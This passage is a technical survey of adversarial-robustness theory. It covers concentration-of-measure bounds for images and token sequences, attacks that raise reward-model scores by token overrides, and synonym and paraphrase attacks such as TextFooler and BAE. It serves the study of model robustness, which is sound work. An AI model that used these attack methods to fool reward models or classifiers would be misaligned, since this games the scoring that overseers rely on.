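### Classes that fill very little of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, found that a robust classifier can exist only if most of a class's probability lies in a set of very small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because a distribution with concentration of measure is typically spread out. The alternative term "localized" avoids the confusion.

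Suppose that all images lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that some classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of them when an attacker may move each image by a Euclidean distance of ε. The theorem then states that at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set S with

volume of S ≤ exp(−nε) · volume of A

where A is the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. The proof has three steps.

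1. At least one class must have a share of at least 1 − δ of its images classified correctly under attack. Let S be the set of points that lie in A and are more than ε from any other label.
2. The expansion of S by ε fits inside A. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, the nth root of the expansion's volume is at least the nth root of the volume of S plus ε times the nth root of the volume of the unit ball.
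3. Since A is no larger than the unit ball, the volume of S is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A. This is never more than exp(−nε) times the volume of A.

In 3,072 dimensions with a budget of 0.1, S must fill less than one part in 10¹³³ of A. This condition is easy to satisfy in a space with so many dimensions. The dark images fill only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of their cube.

A small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove a converse that also assumes the classes are far apart. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier is wrong under attack on at most δ + γ of the images. This classifier gives each class's label to every image within ε of that class's set, and these zones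 can overlap only where the sets are less than 2ε apart.

They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies in a cap with a radius of 0.1 radian and is so concentrated towards the centre that its points are equally likely to be at any distance from the centre, up to the edge of the cap. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite peak density, so the sphere theorem gives no guarantee about it. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes robustly. With a budget of 0.01 radian, an attacker can cross the cut only from the outermost tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, from almost none of the second. The converse proves only that such a robust classifier exists, and finding one may be computationally hard.

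Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how localized real image classes are. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images grouped by which system made them. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box that contains its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote this volume as exp(−λn), so a higher λ means a more localized class. For the dark images, λ is 0.69.

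At 32 by 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.80 for seeds, 0.82 for food and 1.28 for the AI-generated images. At 96 by 96 pixels, the averages were 2.91, 2.27 and 2.70. A λ of 0.80 corresponds to restricting every pixel to 45 per cent of its range, and a λ of 2.91 to about 5 per cent.

At these values, the cube theorem gives no useful guarantee. It begins to apply when the mean squared change per pixel reaches about λ/π. When λ is 0.80, that is about 0.25, enough to turn any image a uniform mid-grey. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fooled even the most robust network they tested on 90 per cent of the images with a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

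The volume estimates are rough. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so at least 30,000 images per class were produced by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The seed classes had only 300 originals each. Variants of 300 photographs probably miss much of a class's real variety, so the true volumes may be larger, and part of the increase in λ with resolution may come from the method. But for the theorem to apply to a mean squared change of 0.001, λ would have to be about 0.003, less than 1/250 of the smallest of these averages.

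### Why larger images are still easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that raising the resolution made classes more localized but easier to attack, whereas they should have become harder to attack if concentration made classifiers vulnerable. The team trained 192 networks using four architectures, each with and without three kinds of defence, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They then measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90 per cent of the images. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this figure for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on food images and more than 20 on AI-generated images.

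The total Euclidean distance did increase, because larger images have more pixels to change. For food, it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, a factor of 2.6. The big MNIST argument suggests that a factor of 6.25, the ratio of the image widths, was achievable. A defender could average each image from 400 pixels wide down to 64 and use a low-resolution classifier, and the attacker would then need at least as large a mean squared change as before. This defence would lose the extra accuracy that comes with fine detail, but it shows that the images themselves don't make the loss of robustness unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks, but the averaging argument points towards the networks and their training.

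### The argument from human vision

Pal and colleagues observe that people still recognize images well after small changes that fool a network. They treat human vision as a robust classifier, so by their theorem natural images must be localized. They add that people seem very robust even though they make mistakes, such as confusing a 6 with a badly written 5. They see this as a weakness in the theorems that start from an error region.

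But people also define the correct answers. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note, the true label of an image may simply be the label a person gives it. If so, human judgement is a perfect classifier by definition, and the error-region theorems don't apply to perfect classifiers. A person can be wrong about the 5 only by another standard, such as what the writer intended. That standard doesn't fit the error-region theorems, because they assume one true label per image, and two writers could draw the same shape while intending different digits.

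The argument works better against the theorems that also cover perfect classifiers. By the reasoning of Fawzi and colleagues, if small changes almost never alter what people see, natural images cannot meet the conditions of those theorems. It is hard to test how often a small change could alter what people see, because attackers find errors in a network by following its gradients or querying it many thousands of times, and neither is practical with a person.

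## Token sequences compared by how many tokens differ

A token can't change slightly the way a pixel can, but this doesn't rule out the theorems. The general theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues works for any distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as long as the inputs are concentrated under that distance. Hamming distance, the number of tokens that differ, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Whether the theorem covers text therefore depends on whether the distribution of texts is concentrated under Hamming distance.

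Inserting a word near the start of a text shifts every later token, so Hamming distance may count a change at almost every position. Edit distance avoids this by counting an insertion or a deletion as a single change. Replacing a token counts as one change under both distances, so an attacker allowed a given number of changes can reach at least as many texts under edit distance. Any guarantee that most texts lie within a given Hamming distance of an error therefore holds for edit distance too.

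### Independent tokens

Suppose first that the n tokens of a text are independent of one another. They need not be equally likely, and each position may have its own distribution. Let S be any set of such texts, with probability P(S). Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved the bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use. The expansion of S by b changes has probability at least

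1 − exp(−b²/n) / P(S)

The size of the vocabulary doesn't matter, because a change costs 1 whichever token replaces the old one.

If S is the error region and the base error rate is 1 per cent, the expansion covers half of all texts once exp(−b²/n) falls to 0.005, and 99 per cent once it falls to 0.0001. The table gives the number of changes needed to reach each level.

| Tokens in the text | Changes to reach half of all texts | Changes to reach 99 per cent | Share of the text changed, for 99 per cent |
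|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 22 | 44% |
| 500 | 52 | 68 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 103 | 136 | 7% |

When a text becomes four times as long, the budget only doubles, so the share of tokens an attacker has to change halves. For short texts the guarantee is weak, since an attacker who replaces 22 of 50 tokens has rewritten almost half the answer. A lower error rate helps the defender very little. At 500 tokens, reducing the base error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million raises the budget for 99 per cent from 68 to 96 tokens.

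A nearly identical bound follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which also applies to scores. If f is a function of n independent tokens, and changing one token never moves f by more than 1, then the probability that f is at least b below its mean is at most exp(−2b²/n). The same limit applies to the probability that f is at least b above its mean. The bound on errors comes from taking f to be the number of token changes needed to turn a text into an error.

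1. A text that is already an error has f = 0. If the mean of f is m, such texts have probability at most exp(−2m²/n). Since they have probability 0.01, m can be at most √(n · ln(100)/2), which is 33.9 for 500 tokens.
2. By the same inequality, at most 1 per cent of texts need 33.9 changes more than the mean.
3. At least 99 per cent of texts are therefore within 68 changes of an error.

These figures are upper bounds. For 10,000 random bits, Talagrand's bound gives 231 changes to go from 1 per cent of inputs to half. Diochnos and colleagues calculated 117 for the same case, about half as many.

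Tokens drawn independently don't form sensible text. If each is drawn according to English word frequencies, a typical result is something like "of ship the and seven". The theorem then concerns a model's errors on nonsense, and the attack usually starts from such text.

### Finding the changes

Talagrand's bound shows that an error exists within 68 token changes, but an attacker who changed 68 tokens at random would probably miss it. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, illustrate this with strings of random bits, where the attacker is looking for a string with fewer 1s than average. With 10,000 bits, flipping 100 well-chosen bits lowers the number of 1s by 100, while flipping 100 random bits typically changes it by only about 10, in either direction. Etesami and colleagues also prove that a method that tests only strings within the allowed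 number of changes can need exponentially many tests.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found a way around this that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is bounded by a fixed power of the text's length n. Their attack moves through the text from left to right, estimating at each position the chance that the text would end up in the error region if all later tokens were random. It replaces the current token with the best available one if that would raise the chance by at least λ, or if the current token has lowered it by at least λ, where λ is about 1/√n. The random completions used for the estimates are mostly far from the original text, but the final text differs from the original in only about √n places. The attacker needs only to query the model, look up the correct answer for any text and draw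 random texts.

A fixed step of λ is too coarse when errors are rare. With 500 tokens, λ is about 0.045, so at a base error rate of 0.01 the attack could leave in place a token that reduces the chance of an error to zero. Etesami and colleagues therefore use relative changes. Their attack inserts the best token if that would multiply the chance of an error by at least exp(λ), or if the current token has divided it by at least exp(λ). For 500 tokens and a base error rate of 0.01, the best λ is 0.136, so exp(λ) is about 1.15.

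The average number of replacements can be bounded by tracking the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise by 4.6, from ln(0.01) to 0. Each replacement adds at least 0.136, while each token left alone subtracts at most 0.0092 on average, or 4.6 over the whole text. The replacements therefore add at most 9.2 on average, which limits their average number to 68. For a text of n tokens and a base error rate e, the limit is √(2n · ln(1/e)). This analysis assumes that the attacker knows each chance exactly. The practical version of the attack estimates the chances by sampling and gives up if one becomes too small to estimate, but it still succeeds with any desired probability below 1 in polynomial time.

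A polynomial-time attack can still need a lot of computation. Estimating a probability of 1 per cent to within about a twentieth of its value takes some 40,000 random completions, and the attacker needs an estimate for every candidate token. For a reward model, the attacker also has to know whether each completion deserves its score. That would require a human judgement each time if the text were sensible, but it is easy with random tokens, because practically all completions are worthless and any high score is an error.

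### Concentration without independence

Concentration of measure doesn't require independent tokens, provided that the dependence between them is weak enough. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent Random variables via the martingale method*, measure dependence by how much one token can influence later text. Take any opening of a text and two possible tokens at position i. The influence η(i, j) is the largest difference this choice can make to the distribution of everything from position j onwards, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Let D be the largest value, over all positions i, of

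1 + η(i, i+1) + η(i, i+2) + … + η(i, n)

D is 1 for independent tokens and at most n for any text. If changing one token never moves a function f by more than c, then

P(f differs from its mean by t or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−t² / (2nc²D²))

Applying this inequality to the number of changes needed to reach an error gives a budget in the same way as McDiarmid's inequality does. For 500 tokens and a base error rate of 1 per cent, at least 99 per cent of texts are within about 146 · D changes of an error. With D = 1, this is more than twice Talagrand's figure because, as Kontorovich and Ramanan point out, the constants in the inequality are not the best possible. With D = 2, the budget is about 290 of the 500 tokens, and a text would need about 17,000 tokens for the budget to fall to a tenth of its length.

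The simplest dependent texts are Markov chains, in which the distribution of the next token depends only on the current one. If the distributions after any two tokens differ by at most θ, a token's influence shrinks by a factor of θ at every step, and D is at most 1/(1 − θ). This bound is 2 for θ = 0.5 and 10 for θ = 0.9. In English, θ is close to 1, so the bound is large. Some pairs of tokens have next-token distributions that hardly overlap, such as "Los", which is usually followed by "Angeles", and "per", which is often followed by "cent".

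Kontorovich and Ramanan compare their result with earlier ones by Marton and Samson. Marton also bounded concentration under Hamming distance, but measured dependence by the average distance between two continuations when they are matched as closely as possible. Samson used the same influences η for sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, under Euclidean distance. His result covers only convex functions, so it is less useful for error regions of arbitrary shape.

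The inequality allows influence to fade fairly slowly. The budget is proportional to D · √n, so it becomes a smaller share of the text as n grows only if D grows more slowly than √n. If influence falls with distance k as k^(−a), with a below 1, D grows roughly as n^(1 − a), so a must be greater than one half for that share to shrink.

### How far dependence reaches in language

Real text easily violates this condition. Suppose a text begins "The following story is in" and continues with either "French" or "German". That one token affects nearly all later ones, so its influence stays close to 1 until the end and D is close to n. Because η is defined by the worst case, one such opening is enough to violate the condition, however rare it is.

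Measurements suggest that the problem isn't confined to rare openings. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used four open-weight language models to measure predictive information in 500 books and 500 scientific documents. Predictive information is how much a stretch of text helps to predict the next stretch of the same length. It grew as a power of that length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66. Each of twelve doublings of the context also made the following words easier to predict, with no sign of a plateau.

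These exponents can be related to D. If a token has influence η on the text beyond some point, it can carry at most η times its own information about that text. This is a standard inequality of information theory. Adding up the contributions of C consecutive tokens gives

predictive information ≤ h · D · (1 + ln(C/D))

where h is the information in one token, given the text before it. Apart from a logarithmic factor, D must therefore grow at least as fast as predictive information. An exponent above 0.5 means that D eventually outgrows √n, and the budget from Kontorovich and Ramanan's inequality then exceeds the length of the text. The measured exponents are all above that threshold, though some only slightly. Lufkin and colleagues caution that their figures come from the models' predictions and need not equal the true information. Their documents are also far longer than typical responses,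 and computer code and formal proofs did not follow a single power law.

Older studies mostly measured the mutual information between two single symbols, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. In a Markov chain, mutual information either falls exponentially with the distance between the symbols or settles at a constant, and *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) cites a theorem that it can never follow a power law. In real text, a power law often fits better, as *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) found for parts of speech. *L²M* (2025) adds that single pairs don't capture dependence among many tokens at once.

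*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) casts doubt on whether mutual information between symbols follows a genuine power law, but accepts that language has long-range correlations. Some of these may come from mixing different types of text. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016), much of the long-range information in a French sample seemed to come from poems, and much of the long-range information in a Wikipedia sample seemed to come from markup.

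### Half the texts in English, half in French

A large D makes the inequality useless, but it doesn't prove that concentration fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Concentration can fail completely in a mixture of two languages. Suppose half the texts in a collection are English and half are French, all 500 tokens long. Names, numbers and punctuation may coincide, but every French text differs from every English one in at least 450 places.

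The set of English texts has probability one half. Expanding it by 68 or even 400 token changes adds no French texts. The concentration function α(b) is therefore at least one half for every budget below 450. The general theorem requires a base error rate above α(b), so it covers only models that are wrong more than half the time.

Suppose that a reward model makes errors on 2 per cent of the English texts and nowhere else. Its base error rate is 1 per cent, as in the table for independent tokens. But it takes at least 450 token changes to turn any French text into one of these errors, so the adversarial risk cannot exceed 50 per cent unless the attacker is allowed to change nine-tenths of the text.

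Applying the theorem to each language separately works only if the distribution of texts in each language is concentrated and the model makes errors in both. English texts also divide into types such as recipes, contracts and poems, and a model may make errors in some types but not others.

A real reward model might still be easy to fool in French, for example by garbling five tokens. Like images that no camera would produce, the resulting texts don't count towards the base error rate, because nobody would write them.

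Etesami and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any kind of dependence between tokens, but for a different attack. The attacker intervenes while the text is being generated, and after each intervention the remaining tokens are sampled again based on the text so far, as they are when a language model writes. If 1 per cent of a model's 500-token responses are errors, an attacker who overrides at most 68 tokens on average can make it produce an error almost every time.

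The result doesn't establish how close that error is to the original response. In the bilingual example, the attacker could replace an opening "Le" with "The", and the rest of the text would then be in English. Someone who can draw complete responses could also find an error without overriding any tokens, after 100 draws on average.

### Responses to a single prompt

A prompt usually fixes the language and the topic, so responses to one prompt are certainly less varied than texts in general, and they might be better concentrated. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures variety with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which it calculates from the average entropy per token. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant sharply narrows the choice of next token early in a response.

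This kind of probability concentration differs from concentration of measure, despite the similar name, and it can make the theorem less informative. Suppose each of 500 tokens is independently a standard choice with probability 95 per cent and one particular alternative otherwise. The branching factor is then 1.22, and two random responses differ in only about 48 places, fewer than the 68 changes that Talagrand's bound requires. A sharper bound could account for how little each token varies, but it couldn't reduce the required number of changes very far. If the errors are the 1 per cent of responses with the most alternative tokens, reaching them from 99 per cent of responses takes about 23 changes, almost half the typical distance.

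Responses to one prompt can also form separate clumps. The first word of an answer to a yes-or-no question largely determines what follows. A request for a slur generator, like the one in Tamber and colleagues' example, leads either to a refusal or to instructions. Suppose 90 per cent of responses refuse and 10 per cent comply, and the reward model overrates one in ten of the compliant responses but none of the refusals. The base error rate is again 1 per cent, but the adversarial risk cannot exceed 10 per cent until the budget is large enough to turn a refusal into instructions.

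How often real prompts produce such clumps is an open question, because no one appears to have published a measurement of concentration for text, either for a whole corpus or for responses to a single prompt. The closest work, *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), defines a robustness radius, the number of words that an attacker can replace with approved substitutes before a given classifier makes an error. This radius depends on the classifier, unlike concentration, which depends only on the distribution of texts.

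Mahloujifar and colleagues' method for images requires only samples and a suitable family of sets, so a similar study of text seems possible. Balls around individual texts would work poorly as the sets, because two sampled texts usually differ at almost every position, so a ball of moderate size around one would contain no others. Sets defined by a count, such as all responses with fewer than ten negations, would be easier to expand.

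### Scores that depend only slightly on each token

The theorem counts a response as an error whether the score is slightly or wildly wrong. McDiarmid's inequality limits how wrong the common errors can be. Suppose that the tokens are independent and that changing one token never moves the score r by more than c. Then

P(r differs from its mean by t or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2t² / (nc²))

At least 99 per cent of 500-token sequences score within 36.4 · c of the mean, where c is the most that changing one token can move the score. If c is 0.02, they score within 0.73 points of the mean, although changing all 500 tokens could in principle move the score by 10 points.

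A similar calculation applies to pairs. Two independent sequences contain 1,000 tokens in total, and their scores differ by less than 51.5 · c in at least 99 per cent of cases. If c is 0.02, that limit is about 1.03 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference of 74 per cent. The model may misrank many of these pairs, and most of the others may be a few token changes away from a misranked pair, but nearly all the misrankings in the sample are by small margins.

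The same reasoning applies to overrating. Let the gap be the score minus the score the response deserves, and suppose that no single token moves the gap by more than c. If 1 per cent of sequences have a gap of at least g, then g is at most 33.9 · c above the average gap, or 0.68 points above it when c is 0.02. Sequences with much larger gaps are possible, but they must be extremely rare and far from typical sequences. At the same c, an attacker who starts from a sequence with the average gap would have to change at least 500 tokens, which is the entire text, to increase the gap by 10 points.

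If c is large, McDiarmid's inequality allows large errors to be common. With c at 2, the score could vary by 73 points in either direction. The value of c depends on how a model reads text. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) proves that, for several older methods of turning a document into a vector, changing one word changes the vector by at most an amount that depends on the document's length. One of these methods, TF-IDF, uses weighted word counts. A score that varies smoothly with such a vector would also have a limited c.

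Modern reward models probably have a much larger c, and they need one to score answers accurately. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" can make a short answer wrong, and the score should then drop sharply. Because c is the largest effect of changing any one token in any context, a single such case makes it large. The inequality then gives a wide range, even if most tokens have little effect and actual scores vary much less.

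### A continuity theorem for transformers

Nearly all current language models and reward models are transformers. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that changing a small enough share of the tokens, but not the last one, can change a transformer's output only slightly. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two sequences of equal length have the same last token and differ in at most a share δ of positions, the outputs differ by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the transformer but not on the length of the text.

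The result comes from the way attention works. Each layer replaces the vector at a position with a combination of that vector and a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The weights cannot become arbitrarily unequal, so changing a small share of positions shifts the average at the end of a long text only a little. Early positions average over few tokens, so a change to the first token can strongly affect the next few positions. Pasten and colleagues show that these positions remain a small share of the total, so in every layer most positions, including the last, change little.

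The theorem requires that each token attend only to the tokens before it, as in most language models, and that the vectors encoding positions stay within fixed limits. Common methods such as rotary encoding meet the second condition, but scaling attention with the logarithm of the input length does not. The theorem also doesn't cover models that write out reasoning before answering if the amount of reasoning grows with the input length.

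Pasten and colleagues consider models that predict the next token, but their proof also holds when the last layer outputs a score. The proof's condition on the last token is easy to meet, because reward models usually compute the score at the last token, which is often a fixed end marker.

Continuity and Talagrand's bound together make the scores of long random sequences nearly constant, without any limit on the effect of a single token. Half of all sequences score at or below the median. By Talagrand's bound, nearly all the others are within δ · n token changes of one of these, so by continuity they score at most ε above the median. The same argument shows that nearly all sequences score at most ε below the median. If δ were 5 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100,000 sequences of 5,000 independent tokens would score more than ε above the median. When two such sequences were misranked, their scores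 would almost always differ by at most 2ε.

The theorem doesn't give the value of δ for any real model. For a response of ordinary length, δ · n could be less than one token, and continuity would then impose no limit. Experiments by Pasten and colleagues suggest the effect can matter at practical lengths. They asked several language models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then changed some of the zeros at random. Changing one zero never altered the predicted next token, and changing nine altered it in only two of the models. Changes near the end had the most effect, and changes near the start had almost none.

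In a more practical test, the models had to detect syntax errors in Python functions. Each of 100 functions appeared in two prompts that differed by a single token, which made the function valid in one and invalid in the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the difference in only 21 per cent of cases, and phi-4 gave the same answer every time.

Such insensitivity itself causes errors. Suppose that changing one sign in a long proof makes it wrong and lowers the score it deserves by 5 points. If the proof is long enough, continuity limits the change in the reward model's score to, say, 1 point. The model must then underrate the correct proof or overrate the wrong one by at least 2 points. This argument requires only a long text in which one token matters a great deal, not concentration of measure or a base error rate. An attacker who searches for edits that raise the score would miss the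 error, because the score hardly changes.

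## Texts compared by meaning

Changing one token can change the correct score for a text, as a wrong sign can in a proof. Inserting "not" into "You can take these two medicines together" reverses the advice. Replacing the original sentence with "It is safe to combine them" keeps the advice, though the two sentences share no words. An attacker limited to a one-token edit could make the first change but not the second, even though only the second preserves the correct score.

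For images, researchers can aim for changes that nobody notices. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) argues that text has no clear equivalent, because readers can always tell two different texts apart. The paper lists four constraints that an attack on text might have to meet: keeping the meaning, adding no grammatical errors, staying close to the original spelling, and not looking tampered with. These can conflict. Replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet meets every constraint except the first, while a heavily misspelled version of the line keeps the meaning but fails the others.

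A rewording can keep a text's meaning and still change the correct output. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that dates English prose, where changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct date. Reward models have a similar problem, because a clumsy rewording of a good answer deserves a lower score. A meaning class therefore has to exclude rewordings that make an answer better or worse.

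### Synonyms, filters and paraphrases

Nobody can list every text in a meaning class, so attacks approximate it. The oldest method is to replace words with supposed synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced *TextFooler*, an attack that looks for replacements among words with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. It then discards any replacement that changes an embedding of the whole sentence too much. Human judges gave the original and altered texts the same label 92 per cent of the time for movie reviews, and 85 per cent of the time for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

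A text's meaning can change even when its label stays the same. In one review, the TextFooler attack turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Earlier studies had often asked only whether the texts were similar, and people may well call two long texts similar when they differ by a few words.

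Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent, so most of the apparent weakness had come from changes in meaning.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had people rate single word swaps from four attacks, shown with the surrounding words. The table gives the share of swaps that scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is unchanged. The maximum similarity is 1.

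| Attack | Source of new words | Filter | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words by embedding | word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 24% |
| PWWS | synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database | none | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 guesses from a language model | sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 7% |
| BAE | 50 guesses from a language model | sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 3% |

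BAE has the strictest sentence filter, but its word swaps are the worst at preserving meaning. It uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" fit most of the same contexts. The filter can miss such swaps because changing one word barely changes a sentence's embedding. Since a typical attack makes several swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 4 per cent of successful attacks preserved the meaning throughout.

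Even a real dictionary of synonyms is a poor source of swaps, because words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" can become "commend" but not "urge", although WordNet lists both as synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS and found that only 20.2 per cent used a synonym for the right sense, while 75.4 per cent used one for a different sense.

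When a filter for synonym swaps lets through some that change the meaning, searching for model errors raises their share. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), human annotators judged that a synonym swap left the sentiment unchanged in 85 per cent of ordinary examples, but in only 71 per cent of examples that a search had selected because the swap fooled the model. A search for swaps that change a model's output will also find swaps that ought to change it.

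Newer work mostly has a language model paraphrase the whole text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3-70B to keep the style and exact meaning. They judged the paraphrases reasonable after small manual checks, but concede that nothing strictly guarantees equivalence. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) adds a second model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether each paraphrased question still means the same. During training, the paraphrasing model gets no reward for paraphrases that fail this check. DeepSeek-V3 can also be wrong, and training could favour paraphrases that exploit its errors.

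### Small shifts and one-way changes

The general theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues needs a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Strict sameness of meaning meets both requirements. If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A, and if B also means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Researchers instead use measures of closeness in meaning, which can violate both requirements.

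Closeness in meaning is not transitive. If a review calls a film "excellent", a reader might accept "very good" as a fair substitute, then "good" for "very good", "decent" for "good", "passable" for "decent" and "mediocre" for "passable", but nobody would accept "mediocre" for "excellent". The risk of changing a text's meaning also grows with the number of swaps. If each swap independently has a 98 per cent chance of preserving the meaning, 20 swaps together have a 67 per cent chance and 40 have a 45 per cent chance. Hauser and colleagues multiply probabilities in the same way, and they suspect that their estimate is too generous because readers probably become less forgiving as changes accumulate.

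This matters because the theorem adds two budgets together, and two changes that a reader would accept separately may not be acceptable in combination. Measuring distance as the smallest number of acceptable swaps between two texts solves the mathematical problem, because this distance obeys the triangle inequality when each swap can be undone. But after many swaps, the text may no longer mean what the original meant. If the model misjudges such a text, it still counts as an adversarial example under the error-region definition, but the attacker has replaced the original answer instead of disguising it.

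Symmetry fails when a change adds or removes information. "The museum is open every day except Monday" implies "The museum is open on Sunday", but the second sentence does not imply the first. A filter that checks only whether the new text follows from the old one would allow the first sentence to be replaced with the second but block the reverse. An attacker restricted to such changes could drop details but never restore them.

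With one-way changes, the theorem needs two concentration assumptions instead of one. The first part of the proof requires that nearly every text can be reached from any large set of texts. The second part requires that nearly every text can reach any large set. These conditions are the same when changes are symmetric, but otherwise one can hold while the other fails.

Research on other kinds of data meets the same obstacle. A set of transformations forms a group if applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying one in the set, and each can be undone. Rotations by any angle form a group, but rotations of up to 5 degrees don't, because two of them can add up to 10. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) points out that most results on training with transformed data hold only for groups, and that the small balls around inputs in adversarial training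 are not groups. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) treats restricted sets such as small rotations separately. It also notes that this line of research assumes the transformations don't change the true label, but synonym swaps often do.

### The meaning-class bound

If the filter is perfect, an attacker can reword a text in any way but can never leave its meaning class. In that case, the size of the budget hardly matters.

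1. The attack starts from a random text in some class C, and every text that the attacker can reach is also in C.
2. If the model judges every text in C correctly, the attack fails, however many changes the attacker makes.
3. The attack can therefore succeed only if C contains at least one error.

The adversarial risk is therefore at most the total probability of the classes that contain an error. If the classes are equally likely, this bound is the share of classes that contain an error. The risk equals this bound if the attacker can reach every member of a text's class.

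With 1,000 equally likely classes of 10 equally likely paraphrases each, a model that misjudges 1 per cent of the texts makes 100 errors among 10,000 texts. If the errors fill 10 classes completely, an attacker gains nothing, because no text outside those classes can be paraphrased into an error, and the adversarial risk stays at 1 per cent. If the errors fall in 100 different classes, every text in those classes is either an error or can be paraphrased into one, so the risk rises to 10 per cent.

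For classes of k equally likely paraphrases and a base error rate of e, the risk at an unlimited budget lies between e and the smaller of k · e and 100 per cent. If errors are scattered at random, the risk is close to the upper limit while classes are small. At a base error rate of 1 per cent, random errors affect 9.6 per cent of classes with 10 paraphrases each and 99.3 per cent of classes with 500 each. Real answers can have far more than 500 paraphrases, so the risk stays low only if the model's errors cluster by meaning.

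Concentration of measure fails completely here, as it does for the mixture of English and French texts. Any 500 of the 1,000 classes hold half the probability, and no rewording turns a text from those classes into a text from the other 500. The general theorem therefore again applies only to models that are wrong more than half the time.

As with the garbled French texts, a misjudged paraphrase that nobody would write doesn't raise the base error rate, but an attacker can still use it. In principle, the adversarial risk could therefore be 100 per cent while the base error rate is zero.

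*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) uses features that stay the same under attack to narrow down the labels a classifier can choose from. If only one label remains, no change of any size can cause a misclassification. For a reward model, the unchanging feature would be the meaning. A model that first converted every response to a standard wording of its meaning, and scored only that, would give all responses with the same meaning the same score. It would be wrong about either all or none of the responses with a given meaning, so its adversarial risk would equal its base error rate.

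Averaging over rewordings approximates this. Hauser and colleagues summed a news classifier's outputs over eight versions of each text, randomly replacing up to 40 per cent of the words with similar ones. The TextFooler attack's success rate fell from 85 to 10 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered texts also fell, from 94.6 to 87.9 per cent. When they also trained the classifier on such replacements, the attack's success rate was 4 per cent and accuracy was 93.8 per cent.

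### Forty synonym slots

The theorems can still apply inside a single class of texts with the same meaning. If an answer has 40 places where the writer could choose between two synonyms, and every combination means the same, the class has 2⁴⁰ versions, about a trillion. If the choices are independent, these versions form a product distribution, and Talagrand's bound applies with n = 40. If the model misjudges 1 per cent of the versions, at least 99 per cent of all versions can be turned into a misjudged one with at most 20 synonym swaps.

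As with short token sequences, the guarantee is weak. When both synonyms in each slot are equally likely, two random versions already differ in about 20 places. An answer with 400 slots needs at most 61 swaps, or 15 per cent of its slots.

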